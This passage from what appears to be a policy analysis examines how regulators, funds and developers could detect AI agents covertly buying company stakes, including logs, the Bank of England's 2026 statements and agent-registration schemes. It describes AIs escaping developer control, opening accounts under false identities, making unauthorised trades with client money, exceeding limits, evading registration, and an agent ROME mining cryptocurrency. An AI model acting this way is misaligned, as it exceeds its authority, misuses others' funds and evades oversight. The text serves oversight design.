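| Logs of the AI's actions | The company that runs or developed the AI | The AI's orders match the trades, and no one's instructions do | Unclear instructions or a software fault |

The first three would mostly turn up human criminals. If the owner of a $500 million account doesn't exist, money launderers are a far more likely explanation than an AI, but the authorities would want to stop the purchase either way.

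Whether these checks work also depends on how the AI got the money. An AI that had escaped its developer's control and opened its own account would need a false identity and an explanation for its funds, so ordinary checks by a bank or broker might stop it before it bought anything. An AI that already managed a fund's portfolio would need neither. It could make unauthorised purchases with real clients' money, through an account in the fund's name that a real manager was responsible for.

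In that second case, the fund is in a better position than any regulator because it knows what it told the AI to do and can compare those instructions with the orders every day. This largely avoids the base-rate problem, since the fund already knows which AI to check and doesn't have to find one among 10,000 buyers. It only has to check whether someone authorised each purchase. There would still be false alarms, because some agents in the earlier trading trials ignored their customers' limits with no sign of trying to gain anything for themselves.

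A record of orders can also look normal if the AI has broad discretion. A fund that tells an AI to buy undervalued companies can't easily object when the AI buys 4% of one. The developer's or operator's logs may help in such cases, because they can include the AI's written reasoning, the tools it used and sometimes its internal activity. When the coding agent ROME mined cryptocurrency, its developers learned what had happened by matching firewall alerts with their own records.

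Logs are useful only if they are complete and the AI can't change them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, leaving its developer with no record of what it does. A company may also be slow to report that its own AI misused a client's money. An outside auditor with access to both the logs and the trades could reduce that delay, but would see a great deal of confidential client information.

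### The Bank of England and proposals to identify agents

The Bank of England's position on AI agents changed during 2026. In April, members of Parliament who had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach received a reply from Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) defended rules that apply to all technologies alike, but said the Bank was keeping them under review. She reported that financial firms were not yet using AI agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still asked for more work on agents in payments and trading.

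By the end of June, Breeden was less confident in the existing rules. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told a conference of central bankers that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unlikely to be realistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. Breeden said that better systems of governance and accountability might be needed, and raised the possibility of a "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash, but she did not announce new rules.

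The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) considers whether regulators can see what AI agents are doing together and step in when necessary. It notes that trading firms still use the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work. For payments, it lists open questions about who authorised an agent, how to trace its actions and who is liable for its mistakes. The Bank is also helping to build Project Logos, a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios.

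The Bank's main worry about trading is that many agents will react alike and worsen a crash. A patient buyer, by contrast, trades steadily and avoids moving prices, so it would never set off a kill switch designed for a crash. The questions about payments are more relevant, because an AI needs money before it can buy anything. If every payment by an agent carried proof of who had authorised it, a bank could refuse any payment that nobody had authorised.

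Several proposals would attach similar information to an agent's other actions. In 2024, the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, so that anyone dealing with it could look up relevant information about it. European financial rules have required something similar for trades since 2018. Investment firms must report each trade by the end of the next working day, with a code for the person or algorithm in the firm that made the investment decision.

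An American version could build on the large-trader number. A firm would register each AI agent allowed to trade, along with a responsible person and a spending limit. The agent's orders would carry its number, and the CAT would store that number. A supervisor could then add up what one agent had bought across every account it managed, which no existing American record shows directly.

The privacy objection is strongest for agents that work for ordinary people. If an agent used the same identifying number at every broker, and perhaps at shops and payment companies, its records could reveal most of its owner's finances. The SEC has just removed names from the CAT for fear of hackers, so it would be odd to build a more detailed database now. Anonymous numbers like the CAT's would reduce the risk, and applying the rule only to agents that trade large sums would exempt most people.

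Tracking orders can also cost far more than expected. The CAT's first budget for 2025 was more than four times the original estimate, even though it records only shares and options. Adding one more number to each order should cost much less than building a new system, but firms would also have to keep the register of agents up to date, and they might have thousands of agents, some running for only a few minutes. They would also need a rule for whether an order counts as the AI's or the person's when an AI chooses the shares and a person submits the order.

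The hardest problem is getting every AI trader to register. An AI that was hiding its purchases would have little reason to identify itself, and one that traded through a person's account could pass for that person. Registration would therefore work best for agents that already have permission to trade, such as one that manages a fund's portfolio. If such an agent tried to buy more than its registered limit, that would be a breach whatever its motive, and the broker could block the purchase.
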